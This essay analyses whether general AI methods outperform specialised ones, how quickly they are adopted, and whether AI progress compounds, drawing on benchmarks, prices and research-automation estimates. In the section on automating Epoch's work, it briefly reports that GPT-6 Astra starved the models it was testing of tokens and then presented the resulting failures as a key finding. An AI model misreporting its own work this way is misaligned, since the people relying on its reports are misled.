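Conventional weather models use a supercomputer to solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from past weather to predict the weather six hours ahead, and it forecast up to ten days ahead by repeatedly using its own predictions as input. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs. A ten-day forecast then took less than a minute on one TPU, while the leading physics model needed about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than the physics model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, height and time ahead. In 2025, the European weather centre that runs the physics model began running a learned model alongside it.

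GraphCast still depended on expert knowledge. It learned from 39 years of records that the same European centre had made by running a physics model and continually correcting it with observations. The physics model fills the large gaps that observations leave over oceans and high in the atmosphere. Each new GraphCast forecast also starts from an estimate of the present weather that a physics model helped to make.

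### Fields where answers come slowly

In chess and Go a program learns the result of a game at once. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, argue that this is why general methods did so well there. "FIL" stands for feedback information loop, the time between making a prediction and finding out whether it was right. They take a million checks as a low estimate of what such methods have needed, and work out the waiting time if the checks happen one after another:

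| Time per check | A thousand checks | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | about 2,700 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | about 19,000 years |

Checking a real chemical synthesis takes from an hour to several weeks. They conclude that in such fields people will have to build in expert knowledge again.

Their reasoning starts from the number of checks a team can afford,

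M = k·B/τ

where k is the number of checks it can run at once, B is the total time and τ is the time per check. As with the parallel attempts described earlier, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of tries. If each try has a 1% chance, a thousand checks make success almost certain, but ten checks give only a 10% chance. Expert knowledge that raised the 1% to 10% would lift the chance with ten checks to 65%.

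The formula is sound, but the table leaves out k, the number of experiments run in parallel. A laboratory that could run 1,000 one-hour experiments at once would finish a million in six weeks. Equipment and materials limit k in physical experiments, and chips don't speed up a chemical reaction, so the argument holds for some fields, but the table's figures of thousands of years are exaggerated. A learner can also reuse results. Rozanov and colleagues cite a model that learned competition mathematics from 817 examples in over 12,000 steps, and they count every step as a check. But repeating an example needs no new experiment, so at an hour per check, the 817 examples would take 34 days, while 12,000 steps would take more than a year.

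Learning algorithms got around the delay in another way in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. A ten-day forecast takes ten days to check, and finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months, but both fields already had decades of past results to learn from. Success therefore depends on how fast new results arrive and on how many a field has already accumulated, and a new field usually has few.

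To test their idea, Rozanov and colleagues asked language models to write fast GPU code for 100 small tasks. A check takes minutes, because the code has to compile, run, give the right answer and then beat a standard version. In the baseline, a model saw the results of its last attempt and tried again. In the other condition it also got advice, written by experts, for the stage at which it had failed. The share of correct programs changed as follows:

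| Model | Without expert advice | With expert advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 2% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 21% | 33% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 18% | 20% |

The advice helped every general model write correct code, but it made little difference to whether the code ran faster than the standard version, which was the purpose of the task. The last two models, which had trained on much more code, gained almost nothing from the advice. Rozanov and colleagues think this confirms that expert knowledge matters most when data are scarce. The results also fit Sutton's view, since Qwen3-Coder without advice did nearly twice as well as the ordinary Qwen3 with it. The experiment can't show whether slow feedback is the cause, because every condition had the same delay. A direct test would vary the delay and keep the task the same.

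### Specialising without expert knowledge

"Specialised" can mean that experts wrote their knowledge into a system, or that the system does only one job. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept Sutton's argument about the first but deny that it applies to the second. They expect that building a protein-folding system will require less and less human knowledge of proteins, but that such a system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

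DeepMind used one general learning algorithm, AlphaZero, for three games, but it trained a separate network for each, and the chess network can't play Go.

Goldfeder and colleagues give three reasons why concentrating on fewer tasks should work better. No learning method is best on every possible problem (the "no free lunch" theorem). Spreading a fixed amount of compute over more tasks leaves less for each. And training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer.

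The theorem is the weakest of these arguments because it averages over every conceivable problem, including ones where the past gives no guide to the future, whereas the problems people care about have a lot of structure in common. The budget argument depends on how much the tasks share. If learning to write code teaches a model something useful for designing proteins, money spent training it on code also improves its protein design. A company that serves millions of users can spread the cost of a general model over all of them, while protein work alone has to justify the cost of a protein model.

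Their view is more convincing for the last stage of development, when developers often take a general model and train it further for one kind of job, as with the coding versions of Qwen and DeepSeek. Those who hold this view also count systems that specialise internally, such as mixture-of-experts models, as specialised. This makes their claim hard to refute, because almost any successful general model could count as a collection of specialists.

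### Scaffolding around agents

Hand-engineered knowledge has returned in the harnesses that developers often build around language-model agents. A harness is a program that prompts the model, runs its code, stores its results and directs its search for better solutions. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) measured how much a harness helps on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which an agent can earn the medals that human entrants competed for.

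The experiments added one feature at a time and kept the model, hardware and time limit the same. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read and write files and run commands itself, instead of sending back code as text for another program to run. After that, the choice of search strategy hardly mattered. The biggest difference between any two strategies was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, which was within the range of chance.

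They then let a single agent work for the full 24 hours with a few simple tools, such as one for submitting an answer and one for running jobs in the background. On 14 of the competitions, teams of agents did no better:

| Arrangement | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent that can delegate to others | 45.2% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% |
| Three agents that can message each other | 33.3% |

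Only the last result is clearly different from the first. The three separate agents produced slightly better solutions in total, but they were worse at picking which one to submit, and this cancelled the gain.

On 30 competitions, the single agent matched or beat four published harnesses with every strong model. With GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, it won medals in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best rival. On a newer set of 40 scientific tasks, it did about as well as the best rival or better. With Gemma 4 31B, the smaller model in the tests, one harness was ahead of the single agent, though not by a clear margin. Hand-written structure seems to help weak models and become unnecessary as models improve, much as expert advice helped the models with less training on code.

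Brilliantov and colleagues chose and tuned the simple agent themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have tuned it more carefully than the competing systems. The tasks also end after a day and have a numerical score that the agent can estimate for itself, so a harness might still be worth having for a job that lasts months or has no clear score. The single agent reread its whole history at every turn, so its model calls cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one competing system. Renting the GPU for a day cost more than either.

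### Where the built-in knowledge goes

In each of these cases people stopped writing some kind of knowledge into the system and began to supply something else.

| Case | What people stopped writing | What they supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Features and weights for judging positions | The rules, which generate games and score them |
| Stockfish | The same | Positions that Leela scored, and a choice of inputs |
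| Protein folding | Geometry in the network | Rotated examples and earlier programs' predictions |
| Weather | Equations of motion | Records that a physics model helped to make |
| Agents | Plans for searching | Training in the use of tools, and a score to aim for |

Much of the specialist knowledge therefore moved into data, rewards and tests. With more chips, a team can play more games, score more positions or predict more protein shapes, but it can't get more records of past weather or more laboratory measurements. For those, general methods still depend on slow work by specialists.

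A model trained on another system's output can surpass that system. Stockfish beats Leela because it combines what it learned from Leela with a much faster search. GraphCast outperformed the physics model used to produce its training records, because those records also contain observations made after each forecast began. SimpleFold had less to draw on besides its teachers' output, and it came close to their performance without clearly passing it.

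The rules of chess were freely available, and DeepMind could program them quickly. Most fields have no equivalent, so someone has to decide what counts as a good result and build a test that a learner can't pass by accident. This takes knowledge of the field, as Lamel's rules for spectrograms did, but a good test can be used to train and check every later model, while her rules served only one program.

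## Whether general methods reach practical use faster

The main reason to expect general methods to spread quickly is that anyone with a new task can start from an already trained model. This has clearly cut the time needed to build a first working system in many fields. It has done much less to shorten the time from a working system to wide use, which depends on how people check, approve and organise work.

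### The argument for speed

The company that trained a general model has already paid for most of the development that a new use requires. The model can read, write and follow instructions, so a person can describe a new task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, without needing a research team. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as one model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data and build a website, jobs that each used to need separate software.

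A general model sometimes does well even in a field that already has specialised systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from its predecessor's 27.6%. Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots, and Anthropic says it improved even at tasks it was not explicitly trained on.

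When the price of a general model falls, all its uses also get cheaper at once, such as sorting letters, translating manuals and reviewing code, whereas a cheaper letter-sorting program helps only companies that sort letters. Some uses of the general model that weren't worth paying for also become worthwhile.

### Sorting letters three ways

Suppose a company gets a million customer letters a year and wants to send each to the correct department among 20. It could write rules, train a model for the task or write a prompt for a general model. Suppose also that a person takes a minute to label a letter with the correct department, and that staff time costs $60 an hour. With any of the three methods, the company labels 500 letters to test the result.

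| | Hand-written rules | Model trained for the task | General model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled letters | 500 | 10,500 | 500 |
| Hours of labelling | 8 | 175 | 8 |
| Other expert hours | 292 | 75 | 17 |
| Cost to build | $18,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost to run for a year | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $100 to $8,200 |

Most of the time spent writing rules goes into exceptions. A letter about a refund might belong to billing, to complaints, or to the lawyers if the customer threatens to sue. A trained model learns these distinctions from examples, but someone has to label 10,000 more letters. A general model has already learned what refunds and lawsuits are, so the company only has to describe its departments and improve the descriptions when test letters are sent to the wrong one. If the company later merges two departments, someone has to rewrite the rules, or relabel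 letters and retrain the trained model, but with a general model they only have to edit a sentence of the prompt.

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each letter and its instructions take 1,000 tokens, a year's letters cost $100 to read with Muse Ember and $8,000 with Fable 5.2. Five-token answers from Fable 5.2 would add $200, and 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer would add $20,000. Few companies would choose Fable 5.2 for this job. Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, passes on Anthropic's advice to use its small Haiku 5.5 model for simple, high-volume work such as classification and routing.

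The specialised model can still be worth building. It costs $13,500 more to build than the prompt, and its lower running costs would recover that in about 20 months compared with Fable 5.2, but in 135 years compared with Muse Ember. A company with 100 million letters a year would recover it in 16 months even compared with Muse Ember.

General models also make specialised ones cheaper to build. Fable 5.2 could label the 10,000 training letters for about $80, compared with $10,000 for staff. That would cut the cost of the trained model to about $5,000. Testing the model on the 500 letters that people had labelled would show how often it was wrong.

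This assumes the three methods sort equally well, which they may not. If customers use product names and abbreviations that rarely appear in public text, the prompt could do badly while the trained model does well.

### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI's 2025 range for the fall in price at a fixed level of performance, 9-fold to 900-fold a year, is too wide to plan with. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured it differently. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

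log(price of running the test) = β₀ + β₁·performance + β₂·t

where t is time in years, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed level of performance. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a customer who cares about cost would choose among those.

The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, was 4.7-fold a year, but it rested on only 13 data points, too few to show that the price fell at all.

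These rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's range partly because newer models use more tokens. If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses five times as many tokens to get the same score, the cost of the job only halves. The study also starts later, so it leaves out the first price cuts after ChatGPT's release.

To separate the causes, the same study looked at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing the fall in open-weight prices by the fall in hardware costs leaves the part due to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation. If prices across all models fell more than open-weight prices, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins.

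| Test | Total fall per year | Better algorithms | Cheaper hardware | Stronger competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

Cheaper chips are the smaller technical cause of the price fall. But some of the gain credited to algorithms depends on compute, since developers often train smaller models for longer to save on inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times the training compute gives roughly a tenfold saving in inference. Part of the price fall therefore comes from moving costs from users to developers.

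The newest abilities get cheaper fastest. The price of reaching the top band of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. If those rates held for two years, a use that costs $1,000 a month would cost about $1 a month at the first rate and about $350 at the second.

Prices have kept falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its new model beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut its token prices by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. On another of OpenAI's tests, the new model wrote just 22% fewer output tokens, which together with the price cut makes its output about 38% cheaper. Savings evidently vary a lot between tasks, and a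 company launching a model has an incentive to publicise the large ones.

### Cheaper to start, more expensive to lead

Existing abilities get cheaper to use over time, but the most capable models get more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their three tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. When they held the cost of a run fixed, progress on GPQA-Diamond was about half as fast.

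The gap has become large on hard office work. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test built from thousands of scattered emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The cost per task ranged from about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 with Claude Fable 5, but even Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

The cost of training a model to a fixed level has also fallen, while the cost of leading runs has risen. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that seven years later a small public program called nanochat reached the same level for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, halving roughly every nine months. Epoch AI's growth rates for training compute and price-performance imply that the cost of a leading run rises more than threefold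 a year.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a large amount of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at that scale takes talented researchers and difficult engineering as well as money. A clerk can now set up a letter sorter that once needed a specialist, but fewer organisations can build the model the clerk relies on.

New uses therefore depend on the terms those few organisations set. Mythos 5.2 is the version of Fable 5.2 with lighter safeguards, and anyone who wants to use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research has to apply for access. In those fields, the wait for permission may matter more than the price.

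### The argument for slowness

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the speed of human and organisational change will do more than technical progress to limit how fast society changes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own pace, and they expected large economic effects to take decades.

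Amdahl's law applies to projects as well as to chips. Building the letter sorter takes one person about six weeks with a trained model and less than one week with a prompt. Suppose the company then needs 26 weeks to connect it to the mail system, check privacy rules, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change how the departments work. The general model cuts the building time by 90% but shortens the whole project by only a sixth, from about 32 weeks to 27.

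Those who expect fast adoption can reply that AI will shorten the 26 weeks too. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can install and test software by itself, and a model can draft a privacy assessment. New companies can also organise around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that change slowly. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the 26 weeks is work a model can do, and how much is waiting for people to agree or for results to come in.

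Kapoor and colleagues think some delays are unwise. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They want institutions to reform so that people benefit sooner, but they also object to the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

### Who uses AI, and for what

By one measure, businesses have taken up AI quickly. The share of firms paying for AI passed 50% in May 2026 in an index from the payments company Ramp (Thoughtworks, *Is AI governance even the right conversation?*, 2026). But Ramp's customers probably aren't typical of all businesses, and the index counts a firm with one subscription the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Thoughtworks also reports that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year, so the running cost of good models can hold back even keen adopters.

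Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints, papers posted before peer review, acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. This shows how fast a general tool can spread among people who already have computers and something to write. It doesn't measure the tool's value, because an author may acknowledge a chatbot for polishing the English and AlphaFold for the central result.

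AI has been slower to come into wide use for whole jobs, partly because models don't yet do them well enough. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard for an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

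The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the test was repeated with newer models in November, none of the six met the employee standard.

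An unreliable model can still save some time. If a task takes an employee five hours, and a flawed draft takes one hour to check and two to repair, the draft saves two hours. Once the drafts are reliable enough to use without checking, the saving jumps to five hours, even if the last improvement in the model was small. Epoch AI has already seen one such jump. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the staff dropped that task from the test and now partly automate it in their daily work.

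The same threshold applies on a larger scale in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out and that Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Better scaffolding around the models accounts for some of the rise. A sixfold gain is fast, but Fable 5's work still fell short of the professional's on about five projects in six.

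AI can speed up building a product without speeding up its adoption. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are about to get money, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issue. A person might have needed weeks for that. But finding out whether equipment sellers will subscribe will take as long as it would for any other newsletter. Mollick considers the model almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but he notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

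### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In computer security, general models have made one stage of a job very fast and left the next one slow. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models so that they can find security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source software on 2 November:

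| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers have fixed | 629 |

Much of the delay comes before any maintainer sees a report. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic says this human review determines how fast the process moves. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that review, in part because some maintainers asked for all the findings.

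Another count suggests that flaws are being fixed even more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Between 8 September and 2 November, that number rose by 15, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had been told of 4,866 more flaws.

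According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the count of 217 includes only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger. *Glasswing* adds that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone. The higher number is probably the better guide, but it still means maintainers have fixed only about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

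Maintainers have good reason to be careful. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that the other six were minor. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the reports they reviewed, so those that reach maintainers without review may be much worse, or Stenberg may define a vulnerability more strictly. A false report takes him about as much reading as a real one.

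Flaws get fixed faster when the people who find them also control the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with Mythos, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. Careful checking before a report seems to help too. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, sends a maintainer a finding only after someone has checked it and can demonstrate the problem. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says 80% are now fixed. That approach would be hard to scale to 38,000 findings, because each one takes time to check.

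A released fix also protects nobody until people install it, and Anthropic's count covers only releases. Glasswing's total effect is larger than the open-source figures suggest, since its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Most of those flaws are in the partners' own software, and outsiders can't see how many the partners have fixed.

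### Drugs and hospitals

Medicine has much longer delays. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues give this as a possible reply to someone who expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine developed with AI, fits this pattern. In 2021 the company announced that it had gone from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug in about 18 months. In September 2026 it began dosing patients in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The whole process would then have taken about a decade, and instant discovery would have shortened it by only about 18 months.

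Kapoor and colleagues start from such delays and ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. More compute could help with the slow stage, but only if regulators came to trust the simulations, and they would need results from real patients to judge whether the simulations were accurate.

Hospitals have reason to be cautious about adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for warning doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, sold by the medical-records software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the infection. The model was specialised, but a general one could rely on the same kind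 of misleading clue. People found the error only because they tested the tool slowly, on real patients.

### Chatbots and electric motors

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied electricity, an earlier general-purpose technology, to explain why computers hadn't yet done much for measured productivity. Power stations began to sell electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach about half until around 1920.

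ChatGPT spread far faster. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users.

These numbers measure different things, however. People could use ChatGPT on phones, computers and internet connections they already had, while factory owners had to replace equipment to use electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its motion to each machine. At first owners often replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little fuel. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in cheaper single-storey buildings. Few owners would tear down a sound factory to do that, so most waited until they needed a new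 one.

Most use of AI so far probably resembles the single large motor. A company that sorts its letters with a prompt but sends them to the same 20 departments saves some sorting time. It would save more by letting the system answer simple letters and pay small refunds, but it would then have to change jobs, spending limits and how it handles complaints.

David's comparison may still be too pessimistic about the speed of this second step. A company can change software without waiting for a building to wear out, and it can try a new arrangement in one department for a month. General models also improve while companies learn to use them, and they can help with the redesign, which electric motors could not do. But a model that changes every few months also gives a company a reason to wait, since next year's model might make this year's redesign unnecessary.

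### Which work changes quickly

Three features of a job seem to matter most. Digital work avoids the delay of making and moving things. If people can check a result quickly, they can trust a machine with it sooner, and developers can train on the checks. If a mistake is easy to undo, people can start using a system before it is perfect. The cases above line up roughly as follows:

| Work | Digital | Quick to check | Easy to undo | What has happened |
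|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic charts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Epoch AI partly automates them |
| Flaws in a company's own code | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mozilla fixed 271 in Firefox |
| Flaws in open-source code | Yes | Partly | Partly | Maintainers fixed about 12% of those reported |
| Sorting parts in a car factory | No | Yes | Mostly | Robots do it on live production lines |
| Warning doctors of sepsis | Yes | No | No | A widely sold tool missed most cases |
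| A new drug | No | No | No | Testing takes most of a decade |

Being digital isn't enough for a method to reach practical use quickly, as the sepsis tool shows, but physical applications aren't always slow. PYMNTS reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, a Google DeepMind model, sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Sorting mistakes are easy to see and correct. At that rate, though, a line that handled 10,000 parts a day would still leave 400 for people to deal with, so the factory would still need some workers.

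The two kinds of software flaw are technically similar, but their results differ, mainly because of who has the time and authority to act. Money could help, since open-source maintainers are often unpaid, and better models could help by producing fewer false reports. Neither would require more organisational change than hiring a few people.

Regulation often covers the jobs that are hardest to check and undo, so it's difficult to tell how much of the delay comes from the rules and how much from the work. If Rozanov and colleagues are right, general methods may also be harder to train in fields with slow feedback, so slow feedback could delay both the first working system and its wide use. In medicine, cheaper chips do little to shorten either delay. They help more in programming and AI research, where much of the work is digital and a computer can check a large part of it.

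## Whether the gains compound

AI companies do a lot of programming and run many experiments. Current models help with both, so companies can use each model to help build the next. Gains compound when each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Otherwise, progress can still be fast, but it won't speed up by itself.

AI progress could compound in three ways. Sales of AI bring in money for more compute, AI improves the chips and code it runs on, and AI does AI research.

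### Revenue that buys compute

When a model does useful work, customers pay for it. The company spends the money on chips and uses them to train a better model, which more customers want. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much revenue the extra compute brings.

Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, and every tenfold increase in compute raises revenue eightfold. The company can then buy eight times as much compute, which raises revenue about 6.5-fold, and the next round raises it about 5.5-fold, so growth slows. If a tenfold increase in compute raised revenue twelvefold, the next two rounds would bring increases of about 15-fold and 18-fold, and growth would accelerate.

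Recent revenue looks like the second case. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 8-fold a year in 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate rises.

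The loop is also slow. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company's compute today reflects decisions he made in 2024. A loop that takes two years repeats only five times in a decade. A company can get chips sooner by outbidding others, but that leaves fewer for the others. Google also gives up some cloud revenue now so that its researchers have enough chips. Because the money comes from customers, slow adoption also slows this loop.

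### AI that improves chips and code

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also made one matrix multiplication used in training Gemini 23% faster. That step took only about 5% of the training time, so the total fell by just 1%.

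Together the two savings were equivalent to about 1.7% more compute. Epoch AI estimates that chip price-performance improves by 49% a year, and at that rate better chips provide the same gain in about two weeks. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for a future TPU, but a change to a chip's design takes effect only when the next chip is made.

Later models have continued this work. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Gemini 4 Argon found changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. That is about the memory of 300 servers with one tebibyte each, which is small for a company whose parent expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026.

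These savings are valuable to a company that spends as much on computing as Google does. But 1.7% more compute hardly improves the model used to find the next saving, so on present evidence this loop adds to progress without compounding much.

### AI that does AI research

The research loop could be much stronger. AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce more capable models or run the same model on less compute. The same chips can then run more copies of the model to do research. But the easiest ideas usually get found first, so each further improvement takes more work.

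Many models of this loop compare the two effects with one number, which Davidson gives as

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a given result takes less compute. Research inputs are the people, AI systems and computing that go into finding better algorithms. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research inputs. If research inputs grow fourfold in a year (two doublings) and efficiency grows 16-fold (four doublings), r is 2. If efficiency only doubles that year, r is 0.5.

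To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

- With r = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes four times as much research as the one before. There are only twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes twice as long.
- With r = 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes about 0.7 times as long.

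In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, and at r = 1 the time stays the same. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time is:

| Doublings of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 13 months | 18 months | 3.5 years |
| 5 | 17 months | 2.5 years | 15.5 years |
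| 10 | 20 months | 5 years | about 510 years |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months. Some other limit would stop the process first, but efficiency could have grown about a thousandfold by then. People call this case a software intelligence explosion because it needs no new chips.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a measured r above 1 would not mean that an explosion had begun. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also models partial automation. It uses elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the rate of discovery directly, usually by making further ideas harder to find, and indirectly, by making the AI that helps with research more capable. If the two effects add up to an elasticity above 1, progress accelerates even if other inputs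 don't grow. The direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated whether AI's help is enough to make up the difference. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For progress to keep accelerating on its own, each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the figure has been rising.

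### Anthropic and Google

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the best outside evidence on how fast the loop is running. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these conclusions and adds that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up.

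METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said the estimate might be too high because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

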